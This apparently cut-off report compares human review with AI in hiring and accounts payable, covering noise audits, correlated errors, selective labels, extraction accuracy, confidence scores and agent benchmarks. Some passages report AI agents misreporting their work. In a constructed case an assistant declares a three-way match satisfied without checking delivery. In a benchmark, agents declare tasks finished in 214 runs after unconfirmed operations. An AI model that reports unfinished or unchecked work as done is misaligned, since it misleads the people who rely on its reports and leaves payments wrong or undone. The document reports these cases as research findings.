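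The formula multiplies r by d, so a weak reviewer reduces the number of errors caught as much as a small sample does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefit payments, found a similar result for flags. When only flagged cases were reviewed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target error rate after the researchers cut the share of detectable errors that AI flags from 80% to 60%. The number was also 17 when they instead made the same cut to reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised these figures to 25 and 24. Ordinary review can catch an error that the AI failed to flag, but in this design nobody rechecks a flagged case that a reviewer got wrong.

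Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for signs of a problem and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. A reviewer therefore has a threshold too. A recruiter who overrules the AI more readily will probably correct more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct results. To raise d without raising w, the firm has to give reviewers better information or training, rather than just telling them to catch more errors.

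Some errors leave no sign. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. A reader can check a citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. If an AI summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, a manager who reads only the summary has almost no chance of noticing. Opening the résumé would raise d, but also raise c and use up the time the summary was supposed to save.

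### Bias and noise

Inconsistent judgements are a source of error even when they are right on average. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots scatter. The extract comes from their book *Noise*, which uses a standard equation for the two kinds of error:

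**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70, and five recruiters give 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80. Their average is 68, so the bias is −2 and its square is 4. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores, and its square is the average of their squared distances from 68. Those distances squared are 144, 36, 0, 36 and 144, which average 72. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from 70, equals the sum of squared bias and squared noise, 4 + 72 = 76.

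Suppose a program gives this applicant 62 every time. It has no noise, and its bias of −8 produces a mean squared error of 64, which is lower than the recruiters'. But if the interview cutoff is 65, three of the five recruiters would advance the applicant and the program never would. A more accurate score can still lead to a worse decision for a particular person, and a consistent system will repeat that decision each time they apply.

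Organisations tend to underestimate noise. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which employees who do the same job separately judge the same realistic case. When one insurance company audited its underwriters this way, executives expected their figures to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%. The audit is easy to run because nobody needs to know the right answer. For the same reason, it can't detect a bias that everyone shares, and a program that gave every case the same score would pass.

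Kahneman says that simple rules can eliminate noise almost completely. That is true of a fixed formula, but an LLM can give the same résumé different scores on different runs, so a firm that wants consistency should test for it. If the system is consistent, its bias is at least easier to correct. An employer that discovers its software scores people with career gaps 8 points too low can change one setting, but correcting the same bias in five recruiters would require changing each person's habits.

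### When every employer makes the same mistake

Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects half of all suitable applicants. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If they share one rule, they may all reject the same half of suitable applicants and accept the other half, so up to half are rejected everywhere. In both cases, suitable applicants get past five of the ten employers on average.

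Using even a few different screening rules can greatly reduce the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. If five employers use one vendor's rule, five use another's, and the two rules err independently, that share falls from a half to a quarter. With four independent rules, it would be about 6%.

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Human judgements aren't fully independent, because hiring managers with the same social biases mistakenly reject similar people, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. Different AI models can also make similar mistakes. In simulations for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), somewhat more applicants failed to get any interview when all firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when firms picked models at random. Having every firm use the same model had a much larger effect. *Algorithmic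 Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real applications screened by one vendor and found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would predict.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by the rest. A firm that hires only its top candidate leaves the runner-up for the next firm, even if both use the same ranking. The calculation with ten employers does not account for this because it uses a fixed pass rate for every employer, regardless of how many jobs there are.

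They are right about the totals, but a shared rule can still change who gets the jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents a model with two firms in which a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of the people hired. Hedden and Raghavan explain that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one. They accept this objection and suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores, but doubt that firms could easily do it.

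They are less worried that the same people will lose out year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. But whether the same people keep losing out depends on the type of mistake. Someone rejected at every employer by the six-month unemployment filter from the survey by Fuller and colleagues stays unemployed, and so keeps failing the filter.

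Shared errors also matter in invoice processing. If many firms use the same software, a fraudster who finds an invoice format that passes its checks can send invoices in that format to all of them. But this repetition also makes the fraud easier to trace, because once one firm discovers it, the others can search their payment records for the same bank account.

### What firms never learn about rejected candidates

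Employers' ignorance about the people they reject is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the true outcome, or "label", is available only for the cases the decision-maker selected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In one, the outcome exists for everybody but is hidden for those who are rejected. In the other, the outcome occurs only if the person is accepted.

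For most invoices, the correct amount exists even if the firm doesn't know it when it pays. The supplier delivered either 10 pumps or 12, so an auditor can discover an overpayment months later and ask for the money back. Hiring differs because a rejected applicant never does the job, which leaves no performance for an auditor to check.

The employer therefore can't calculate its rate of wrong rejections from its own results. If software advances 36 of 233 applicants and 30 of them prove suitable, the employer knows that it made 6 wrong acceptances. But its records would look the same whether the 197 rejected applicants included no suitable people or a hundred. Retraining the software on these records doesn't help much, since they contain no examples of rejected people who did well.

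Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried three ways around the problem, using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm:

- They looked only at applicants who had been interviewed, and checked whether those with higher algorithmic scores were more likely to be hired.
- They estimated outcomes for the others from interviewed applicants with similar recorded characteristics.
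- They used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and that some screeners were more lenient than others. Applicants whom strict screeners chose did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the strict screeners' higher bar wasn't finding better people.

The second method gives an estimated hiring rate of 32% for applicants picked by a conventional algorithm, compared with 10% for those picked by the firm's human screeners. But the conventional algorithm reduced the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%. The researchers also built an algorithm that favours applicants whose prospects are uncertain, because the firm learns more from interviewing them. It raised that share to 24.3%, and the estimated hiring rate was still 27%.

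These estimates come from past records, and their main outcome is whether the firm would hire someone, which depends on its interviewers. If the interviewers are biased, an algorithm that predicts their choices will look better than it is. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small group of hires, though those ratings were consistent with the main estimates.

The screener comparison worked only because the screeners disagreed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the general idea that one decision-maker may accept a person whom another would have rejected, which reveals an outcome that would otherwise be missing. A perfectly consistent rule removes that evidence along with the noise. An employer that adopts such a rule can recover some of the evidence by letting a few randomly chosen applicants past the filter, as Bana recommends.

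### Rules against case-by-case judgement

The strongest argument for letting software decide is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those a fixed rule made from the same information. He found that the rules were seldom worse than the experts and often better.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence since then. In one analysis of 136 predictions, rules were more accurate than experts by at least about five percentage points in 46%, about equally accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%. In a later analysis of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

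The pattern holds for hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of employee selection and academic admissions. Combining the data by rule rather than by expert judgment improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. Even experts who knew the job and the organisation did worse than the rule.

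Recht argues that the way researchers score decisions almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper and 70 of them would do well. A rule that advances all of them is right 70 times. A recruiter who knows that 30 are unsuitable and tries to pick them out without further information will be right only 58 times on average (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). To beat the rule, the recruiter has to know something that isn't in the data.

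This evidence covers only some of today's software. Meehl's case rests largely on actuarial rules, which people derive from the recorded outcomes of earlier cases. A disqualifying question is a mechanical rule, but often nobody has tested it against job performance. An LLM that rates résumés from a written prompt may also lack data on how the employer's past hires performed. Even rules based on real outcomes go out of date as applicants and jobs change.

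The main objection to mechanical rules is that they omit rare but decisive facts. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A rule based on past Fridays predicts a trip to the cinema, but anyone who has seen the cast would predict otherwise. A recruiter may know that an applicant's last employer gives everyone the title "coordinator", and a clerk may know that a supplier's warehouse burned down last week, so its invoice for a delivery yesterday makes no sense.

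People can improve decisions in such cases because they have information that the software lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore recommends asking whether human judgement improves on the best algorithm an organisation can use, rather than which of the two is better on average. This is a reason to have reviewers look for facts the software lacks rather than weigh the same facts again.

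Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice a decisive fact the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, but pointed out that they also see such facts where there are none. The remedy was to record when an expert overrules the formula, and to ignore the expert if the formula would have done better. An accounts payable department can do this for its clerks because it can check later whether an invoice they stopped was faulty. An employer can do it only when a recruiter advances someone the software would have rejected, because it never finds out how well a candidate the recruiter turned down would have done the job.

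## Tests of AI reading invoices

The best AI models now read more than nine in ten invoice fields correctly, at least on short documents. But to skip human review, a firm also has to know which fields are wrong, and the confidence that models report is a poor guide. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Singapore bank OCBC, got much better results by running separate checks on each value. Its system still accepts fields at error rates too high for payment data.

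### How accuracy varies by document, field and model

Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models on three public document collections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all of them, with 96.5% of fields correct on clean synthetic invoices, 92.7% on scanned invoices and 87.5% on scanned receipts. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 nearly matched it on the clean invoices, at 96.0%, but got only 69.2% on the receipts. A firm therefore can't rely on a test with clean documents to predict how well a model will read its scans.

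Accuracy also depends on the form in which the model receives the document. When the researchers first converted the images to text with Docling, an open-source tool, the best score on scanned invoices fell to 64.0%. Yashwant and colleagues tested Docling on 102 invoices and found that it got 63% of fields right, compared with 94% for LlamaExtract, a commercial service built on an LLM. Both did worse on line items, at 58% and 91%.

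Some of the fields that are hardest to read matter most for payment. On the clean invoices, models did worst on the IBAN, an international bank account number, where they confused zero with the letters O and U. Dates are hard because a page often has several. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested models on synthetic bank checks with four fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones, because it listed every string that looked like a date.

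Training a model on a firm's own documents can fix such mistakes, but the model may then read other documents poorly. A small open model that Patel and colleagues trained on about 3,000 checks scored 0.983 out of 1 on new checks of the same kind, but 0.593 on checks from a different source. Every training example was dated 2024, and the model gave the date of all 400 checks from the different source as "06/05/2024".

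### From correct fields to correct invoices

A single wrong field can spoil an invoice, so whole-invoice accuracy is lower than field accuracy. The OCBC study covers 19 types of invoice field. If a model reads each of 19 fields with 99% accuracy and the errors are independent, the chance that an invoice has no error is

**0.99^19 ≈ 0.83**

If an AI read 19 fields on each invoice with 99% accuracy per field, and errors in different fields were independent, about one invoice in six would contain a mistake. At 95% accuracy per field, 38% of invoices would be error-free, and at 90%, 14% would be. For 99% of invoices to be error-free, accuracy per field would have to be about 99.95%.

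The real share of error-free invoices is higher, for two reasons. Many invoices don't contain all 19 fields, and those in the OCBC test averaged about ten. At 99% field accuracy, that gives 90% error-free invoices. Errors also cluster, because a blurred scan can ruin several fields on the same invoice. With 19 fields at 99% accuracy, the share of error-free invoices could range from 81%, if no invoice has more than one error, to 99%, if every invoice with an error has all 19 fields wrong.

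On difficult documents, the newest models also do much better on individual fields than on whole documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored systems on 100 synthetic business documents averaging 26 pages, using F1, a measure that penalises both missing and surplus values. GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 96.3% but got only 59% of documents completely right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1, 93.1%, but got 61% completely right, so a firm choosing by F1 would have picked the model with fewer perfect documents. The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract. They chose documents that current systems fail on, so results should be better on ordinary invoices.

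An F1 score can also make a system look better than it is. If software finds the right date on every check but adds a wrong one on 59% of them, its F1 score for dates is still 0.77, although its date output is fully correct on only 41% of checks. GPT-5's results in the check study were similar. It scored 0.77 on dates and 0.93 overall, but got all four fields right on only 42% of checks.

### What a model's own confidence is worth

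Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on collections of real invoices (DocILE), synthetic invoices (FATURA) and advertising order forms (VRDU). They asked each model to return every field it found with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Between 52% and 64% of the values matched the reference answers.

Accuracy in the OCBC test was far lower than in the other studies, partly because the marking was strict. Names and addresses had to match exactly apart from capitals, accents and punctuation, so "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" counted as wrong where the reference had "Cumulus-Lake Charles", though the difference might not matter to an accounts payable clerk. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) found that GPT-4o got about 27% of a sample of DocILE fields wrong, compared with nearly half in the OCBC test. The two studies used different models, fields and marking rules, so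 their error rates aren't directly comparable.

The studies use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well confidence separates correct values from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct values have confidences of 98, 96 and 90, and two wrong ones have 95 and 85. The correct value has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct value has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

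The models' own signals scored between 0.54 and 0.74. In one case, Gemini gave the issue date of a broadcast confirmation as 08/06/2020, with a confidence of 99.5. The correct date was 07/21/2020. Gemini had copied a printer's time stamp from the footer, and it read the stamp perfectly, so the reading itself was not uncertain.

Jin and colleagues also asked the same model five times and counted how often the answers agreed. This method catches random errors. If a model varies between two values and picks the wrong one 40% of the time, all five answers will be wrong only about 1% of the time (0.4^5), and in 91% of cases the answers will disagree, revealing the problem. But if a model reads the footer stamp as the issue date on every run, its five wrong answers will agree and look certain. The five-run method did no better than a single stated confidence in the OCBC tests, and only slightly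 better in Kumar's (0.74 against 0.69).

Another option is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. These scored 0.71 in Kumar's test. Kumar points out that they measure the model's certainty about its output, while many errors come from the page. If a smudge makes an 8 look like a 3, the model can assign a high probability to "3".

### Three checks on each value

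The OCBC system checks each value after the model extracts it. It first runs separate text-recognition software over the page and searches the resulting text for the value. If the value doesn't appear, that is a strong sign of an error. If it appears several times, the system records the source as ambiguous. It then runs three kinds of checks, with 34 measurements in all.

- **Legibility.** The system measures the sharpness, contrast and print size of the spot where the value appears, and compares the model's reading with the text-recognition software's. It also counts characters that are easy to confuse, such as 0 and O or 5 and S. The model's stated confidence goes in here as one measurement among many.
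- **Position.** The system finds the nearest likely label, preferably a word to the left on the same line, and otherwise one directly above. It measures the distance from label to value in multiples of the label's height, so that page size doesn't matter. It then retrieves up to 50 past documents with a similar layout and calculates how likely this field is to sit in that position. If it finds no similar documents, it falls back on where the field tends to sit across all layouts. This check caught the footer date.
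- **Rules and a second model.** The system tests whether dates and currencies are valid, whether net amount plus tax equals the total, and whether any check digits are right. It also records whether the other model returned the same value.

A program called LightGBM combines the measurements into one probability that the value is correct. If the two models disagree, the system selects the value with the higher probability. LightGBM is trained on documents whose right answers are known, and it builds 200 small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. It can also show how much each measurement raised or lowered the probability, so a clerk could see that the system held a value because the models disagreed.

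The position and legibility checks contributed most to the result, at 49% and 39%. The rules added little on these documents because wrong values usually had a valid form. Arithmetic checks have a similar limitation, since totals can add up even when the supplier's name is wrong. In the results from Yashwant and colleagues, Docling's output passed 80% of the consistency checks although only 63% of its fields were right.

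### How the system sets its threshold

The firm chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted fields, such as 10%. The system then tries different thresholds on labelled documents that it didn't use in training. For each threshold, it counts how many fields it would accept and how many of those are wrong.

An observed error rate just below the target could be luck, so it isn't enough to show that the true rate meets the target. Suppose the target is under 10%, and 18 of the 200 fields accepted at some threshold are wrong, a rate of 9%. If the true rate were 10%, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing 18 or fewer errors. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be only about 3%, so a firm that found 12 errors could be fairly confident that the true rate is under 10%.

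OCBC uses a statistical method called Learn-Then-Test, which makes such a comparison for each candidate threshold. The method requires stronger evidence when it tests more thresholds, since one of many may pass by chance. Of the thresholds that pass, the lowest lets the most fields through. The guarantee holds only if later documents resemble the labelled ones.

### How many fields clear without review

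The combined score raised the AUROC to at least 0.90 in every test and at least 0.99 on the synthetic invoices. The table compares the full system with the better of the two models' stated confidences.

| | DocILE: real invoices | FATURA: synthetic invoices | VRDU: advertising orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, full system | 0.92 | 0.997 | 0.93 |
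| Fields cleared at 5% error, stated confidence | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Fields cleared at 5% error, full system | 28.1% | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| Fields cleared at 10% error, stated confidence | 1.6% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Fields cleared at 10% error, full system | 49.4% | 72.3% | 70.8% |

At the 10% target, stated confidence clears 0.1–7.0% of fields, depending on the model and collection, while the full system clears 49–72%. Tightening the target to 5% cuts the full system's share on real invoices from about half to just over a quarter. The study reports no results for a target of 1% or lower.

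Extraction accuracy also limits these figures. Gemini got 53.8% of its DocILE values right, so even a score that perfectly separated right values from wrong ones could have passed only about 60% of them at a 10% error rate (53.8 ÷ 0.9). Both models are fairly small, and more fields would probably pass with a stronger one.

An error rate of 10% is far too high for payment data. At that rate, if a firm accepts the amount due on 10,000 invoices, up to 1,000 amounts may be wrong. A three-way match would stop many of them, but a clerk would then have to resolve each one as an exception. A wrong bank account number is worse. Under the cost rule for thresholds, a $15 review of the account on an $11,400 invoice paid for itself once the chance of error exceeded about 0.13%. The 10% target is about 76 times that level, and the 5% target is about 38 times. Jin and colleagues themselves describe a single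 misread account number as a critical error.

The tests didn't cover bank account numbers, which aren't among the 19 invoice fields. The rules might be more useful there, since an IBAN includes check digits that expose most misreadings. A sensible firm would set a much stricter target for account numbers and amounts than for a supplier's email address.

The true error rate may also be lower than the measured one. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, ran a similar system on receipts with a 10% target and had three people recheck 149 accepted fields. They found two errors (1.3%), fewer than the automatic check, which had marked some correct fields as wrong. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 4.8%. Even 1.3% is ten times the break-even rate for the bank account.

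A system that clears half the fields can clear far fewer than half the invoices, because an invoice skips review only if the system accepts every field that matters. If each invoice had ten such fields, each with an independent 49.4% chance of acceptance, fewer than one invoice in 1,000 would skip review. The real share is surely higher, because a clean invoice in a familiar layout will tend to pass on most fields. Clerks may still have to open most invoices, but they would have fewer fields to check on each.

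### New layouts and clustered errors

The position check is weakest on layouts that are new to the system. Jin and colleagues consider this a mild limitation, because banks mostly process the same forms repeatedly and the system should send unfamiliar ones to a person. That seems fair for a bank, but less so for a manufacturer with hundreds of occasional suppliers. The system also needs correct answers to learn from. The researchers suggest using previously approved documents, although those will include any mistakes that clerks missed.

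Confidence scores can become much less reliable on new kinds of document. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, built a confidence score that achieved an AUROC of 0.91–0.94 on document types like those it had learned from, but only 0.61–0.79 on two unfamiliar types of form. A confidence threshold that was safe for last year's suppliers may therefore be unsafe after a firm acquires a company with different suppliers.

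The statistical guarantee usually treats fields as independent evidence, but fields on the same page tend to go wrong together. Gurram estimated that this roughly halves the evidence, so 2,000 fields count for about 1,000. A common, simpler way of setting the threshold gave an average error rate of 9.6%, just inside the 10% target, but the rate exceeded the target in nearly half of 40 random divisions of the data. A version of Learn-Then-Test stayed within the target in 39 of the 40, but accepted 17% of fields instead of 32%. A stricter guarantee that treated each receipt as one piece of evidence accepted only 6%.

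Much lower error rates are possible on a narrow task. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in government use in Bangladesh, with models trained on about 130,000 labelled pages. The system scores each field by the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of its text, and sends a page to a quick check only if every field scores at least 0.99. On the simpler of two tasks, reading index pages, 53% of pages qualified, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct.

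These pages have only two fields that vary, a record number and a list of plots, and a person still looks at every page. Accuracy also differed between villages, and in 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the quick-check pages were correct. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that pass. A firm could sensibly do the same with each new supplier.

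## Tests of AI deciding about invoices and payments

The strongest AI models now complete nearly every simulated payment task without overpaying, while weaker ones often pay twice or pay too much when a seller cheats. An AI system that has every figure right can still approve an invoice the firm shouldn't pay yet if the rule it applies is out of date.

### An approval under an outdated procedure

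In *TRACE*, Amazon researchers Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) construct a case of this kind to demonstrate a tool that diagnoses AI agents' mistakes. An accounts payable clerk asks an AI assistant to validate a $45,000 invoice from Acme Consulting before the clerk submits the payment. The clerk types the amount into the request, so the assistant doesn't have to read it from a scan.

Since October 2024, company policy has required extra checks on professional services above $25,000. The procurement office must review the purchase, someone must document three competing quotes or justify using a single supplier, and lawyers must review the contract. But nobody updated the written procedure the assistant follows, which still sets the limit at $50,000.

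| Step | What the assistant found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpret the request | A $45,000 payment to Acme Consulting | Understood it correctly |
| 2. Look up the procedure | Standard checks apply below $50,000 | Chose the standard checks, although the current limit is $25,000 |
| 3. Check the supplier | Approved and low risk, but marked as needing procurement review | Ignored the mark |
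| 4. Match the purchase order | Same amount, but procurement approval is pending and there is no record of bids | Ignored both gaps and treated the three-way match as satisfied |
| 5. Check the contract | A valid agreement for 2024 | Accepted it without searching for procurement rules |
| 6. Check the budget | $127,500 remaining | Correctly found the budget sufficient |
| 7. Answer the clerk | No failed checks | Advised the standard approval by the accounts payable manager |

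The procedure lookup failed, but all the software worked and the payment went through. Nobody noticed the problem until internal auditors flagged it. The clerk then complained that they had followed the assistant's instructions exactly. The clerk had formally submitted the payment, but the assistant's advice had determined the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the oversights in steps 3 to 5 to the old procedure, which didn't call for checking those fields. That explains the cause but is too lenient on the assistant, because a careful clerk who had never heard of the new policy might still have asked why procurement approval was pending. The assistant also declared the three-way match satisfied after looking up only the purchase order, with no record that Acme had delivered the work. Zhao and colleagues don't list this among its mistakes.

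Until someone corrects the procedure, the assistant will give the same bad advice on every professional services invoice between $25,000 and $50,000. The procedure's next review was scheduled for January 2025, three months after the policy changed.

The researchers tested their diagnostic tool on 60 constructed conversations with known faults. Twelve involved outdated procedures, and others involved missing information or searches that failed because one text used "guard" and another "security". The tool located the faulty step in 73% of cases and recommended the right correction in 82%. In a separate comparison on ten of the longer cases, it located the faulty step in 40%.

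The tool looks for signs that a user is dissatisfied, so it is better suited to wrong rejections, which suppliers complain about, than to wrong acceptances that nobody notices. If the auditors had missed the Acme payment, the clerk would have had no reason to complain, and there would have been no sign for the tool to detect.

### Language models and lawyers on legal invoices

An early comparison of AI with human reviewers came from Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models and a group of human reviewers on 50 law firm invoices, some real and some synthetic. The task was to approve or dispute each invoice under a set of billing guidelines and to identify which of the 492 line items broke them, for example by charging for clerical work or combining several unrelated tasks in one entry. A panel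 of nine experienced reviewers set the correct answers.

The table shows the two most accurate models, the least accurate one and the three human groups. The score for line items is F1, as in some of the extraction tests.

| Reviewer | Correct invoice decisions | F1 on line items | Seconds per invoice | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 0.81 | 8.7 | Free preview |
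| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.63 | 3.6 | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82% | 0.59 | 21.5 | $0.01 |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 0.43 | 195 | $4.27 |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 0.40 | 258 | $4.47 |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 0.37 | 317 | $4.17 |

The models' speed and cost advantages are so large that the details of the study's design hardly matter, but their accuracy advantage is less certain. The human reviewers saw only the invoice and the guidelines, but in their usual work they would also know about the legal case and the client's history with the firm. The researchers also refined the models' prompts repeatedly to improve accuracy. If they used the same 50 invoices to do this, the models' scores are somewhat too high. And if a model gets 46 of 50 invoices right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

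A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which type of error a model makes. A model that wrongly approves four invoices and one that wrongly disputes four both score 92%. The first may cost the client money, while the second causes four needless disputes between the client and its lawyers.

Some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion. The nine panel members agreed strongly on which items to dispute, but much less on why. The human reviewers were also asked whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, given business relationships and what they could enforce. On average, they changed about 20% of their decisions, and their agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%. Six of the eleven reviewers moved closer to the panel, three moved further away and two changed nothing.

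All six models are well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. The study is decent evidence that AI can apply written billing rules more accurately than people working from the same documents. It doesn't test what happens when the rules are wrong, as in the Acme case.

### Building an agent to screen invoices

The rules for reviewing invoices often aren't fully written down, so whoever sets up the software has to ask about them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this by having each one build an agent that reviews supplier invoices and flags those that a person should stop and examine. The model can question a simulated business user, who reveals details only when asked. The sample data leave out several types of fault, so a model that doesn't ask about them has little chance of building an agent that catches them.

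The researchers then run the finished agent on 60 new invoices. 30% of the score depends on whether the agent correctly decides to flag an invoice or not, and another 30% on the share of faulty invoices it catches. The rest depends on naming the type of fault and giving a useful reason. This scoring penalizes false alarms less than missed faults, because an agent that flagged every invoice would get the full 30% for catching faults.

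Each model builds three agents separately. The main measure takes the lowest of the three scores on each invoice, then averages across invoices, so a model does well only if all its agents work. All seven models ran with the researchers' own coding tool. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also ran with Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 with Codex. In each setup, the researchers tried the model with and without instructions to write its own tests and improve the agent before submitting it. The table shows the three models they ran with two tools.

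| Model and coding tool | With self-testing | Without self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' tool | 26% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, researchers' tool | 25% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, researchers' tool | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16% | 81% |

Across all seven tasks in the benchmark, Srivastava and colleagues found no significant effect of self-testing for any of these three models, so these swings don't show that self-testing helps with one tool and hurts with another. With only three agents per setting, one bad agent can ruin the result. The agents that Opus 4.8 built with the researchers' tool and self-testing averaged 72%, but the lowest of the three scored 25%. A firm that has a model build one screening agent could therefore get an excellent one or a very poor one.

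The firm also can't rely on the model's own tests to tell them apart. In the one invoice build whose progress the researchers tracked, the score on the model's own tests rose by 55 points while the score on the new invoices didn't change. Across the benchmark, the models' own test sets had a median of only 7.5 examples. A finance team should set aside some invoices that the builder never sees, including examples of every fault the team cares about.

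People did better on this task. Two participants, allowed to use an AI coding assistant, each built an agent that scored 99%, and rated the task among the easier ones. Across all tasks, people drew out 83% of the requirements from the simulated user, compared with 65% for the best model. Asking more questions was associated with better agents overall, but the link was weak or absent among models of similar ability.

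### When a delivery record changes midway

An invoice can also become wrong while the software is processing it. For example, a warehouse might record ten pumps as received and then reject two as damaged. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this situation among 24 simulated tasks.

The agent receives six supplier invoices and must match them line by line against purchase orders and goods receipts, list every discrepancy, and post only the invoices that match completely. It passes only if it gets the whole set right. Ten of the 15 models passed when all the records were final from the start, making this one of the two tasks in the benchmark that models completed most often.

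In another version of the test, the agent starts with an outdated goods receipt. When it opens the receipt, it gets a notice that the warehouse has rejected some units, so one of the invoices no longer matches. The notice gives the location of the current receipt, but the agent has to open the record again to see it. Only four of the 15 models passed this version, all of them among the ten that had previously succeeded.

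This correction should have been easy to handle, because the agent was told about the change, usually before it had posted anything. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance may account for some of the failures. But results were similar in a purchasing task, where the number of office chairs needed rose from 36 to 44 and a different supplier became cheapest. Seven models succeeded without the change but failed with it, and none did the reverse.

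Zhu and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights and at most 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. The results don't show how the best commercial models would perform. They are relevant to a firm that wants to keep supplier data on its own machines and might choose a model after testing it only on complete, unchanging records.

### When the system doesn't confirm a payment

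Suppose an agent posts an invoice and the accounting system returns "submitted" without confirming that the posting worked. If the agent assumes it worked, a valid invoice may remain unpaid. If the agent posts the invoice again, the firm may pay twice. The agent should check the ledger first.

Zhu and colleagues created this situation in 12 of their tasks, three of them in finance and the others in travel, customer service and software. Each model did every task twice. The unconfirmed operation had worked in one run and not in the other, but the model saw the same message both times.

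When the operation had worked, the models completed 67 of 180 runs, about the same as the 70 of 180 they completed with ordinary confirmations. When it had not worked, they completed only 14 of 180. The message appeared in 310 runs overall, and the agents responded in three ways:

- In 63 runs, they checked whether the operation had worked before trying again.
- In 12 runs, they repeated the operation without checking.
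- In 235 runs, they did neither, and in 214 of these they went on to declare the task finished.

So these agents were much more likely to leave something undone than to do it twice. In accounts payable, that would mostly mean valid invoices left unpaid, which suppliers would eventually chase. But the figures pool all 12 tasks, and the rates for invoices alone could differ. A firm can make the problem less likely by having the accounting system report the final status of each posting, so that the agent doesn't have to check separately.

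### Duplicate payments and dishonest sellers

Duplicate payments are much more common when someone asks for them. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of which cheated. Each model did 80 payment tasks, for 960 runs in total. The models paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, and had to answer the client's question and submit an expense report.

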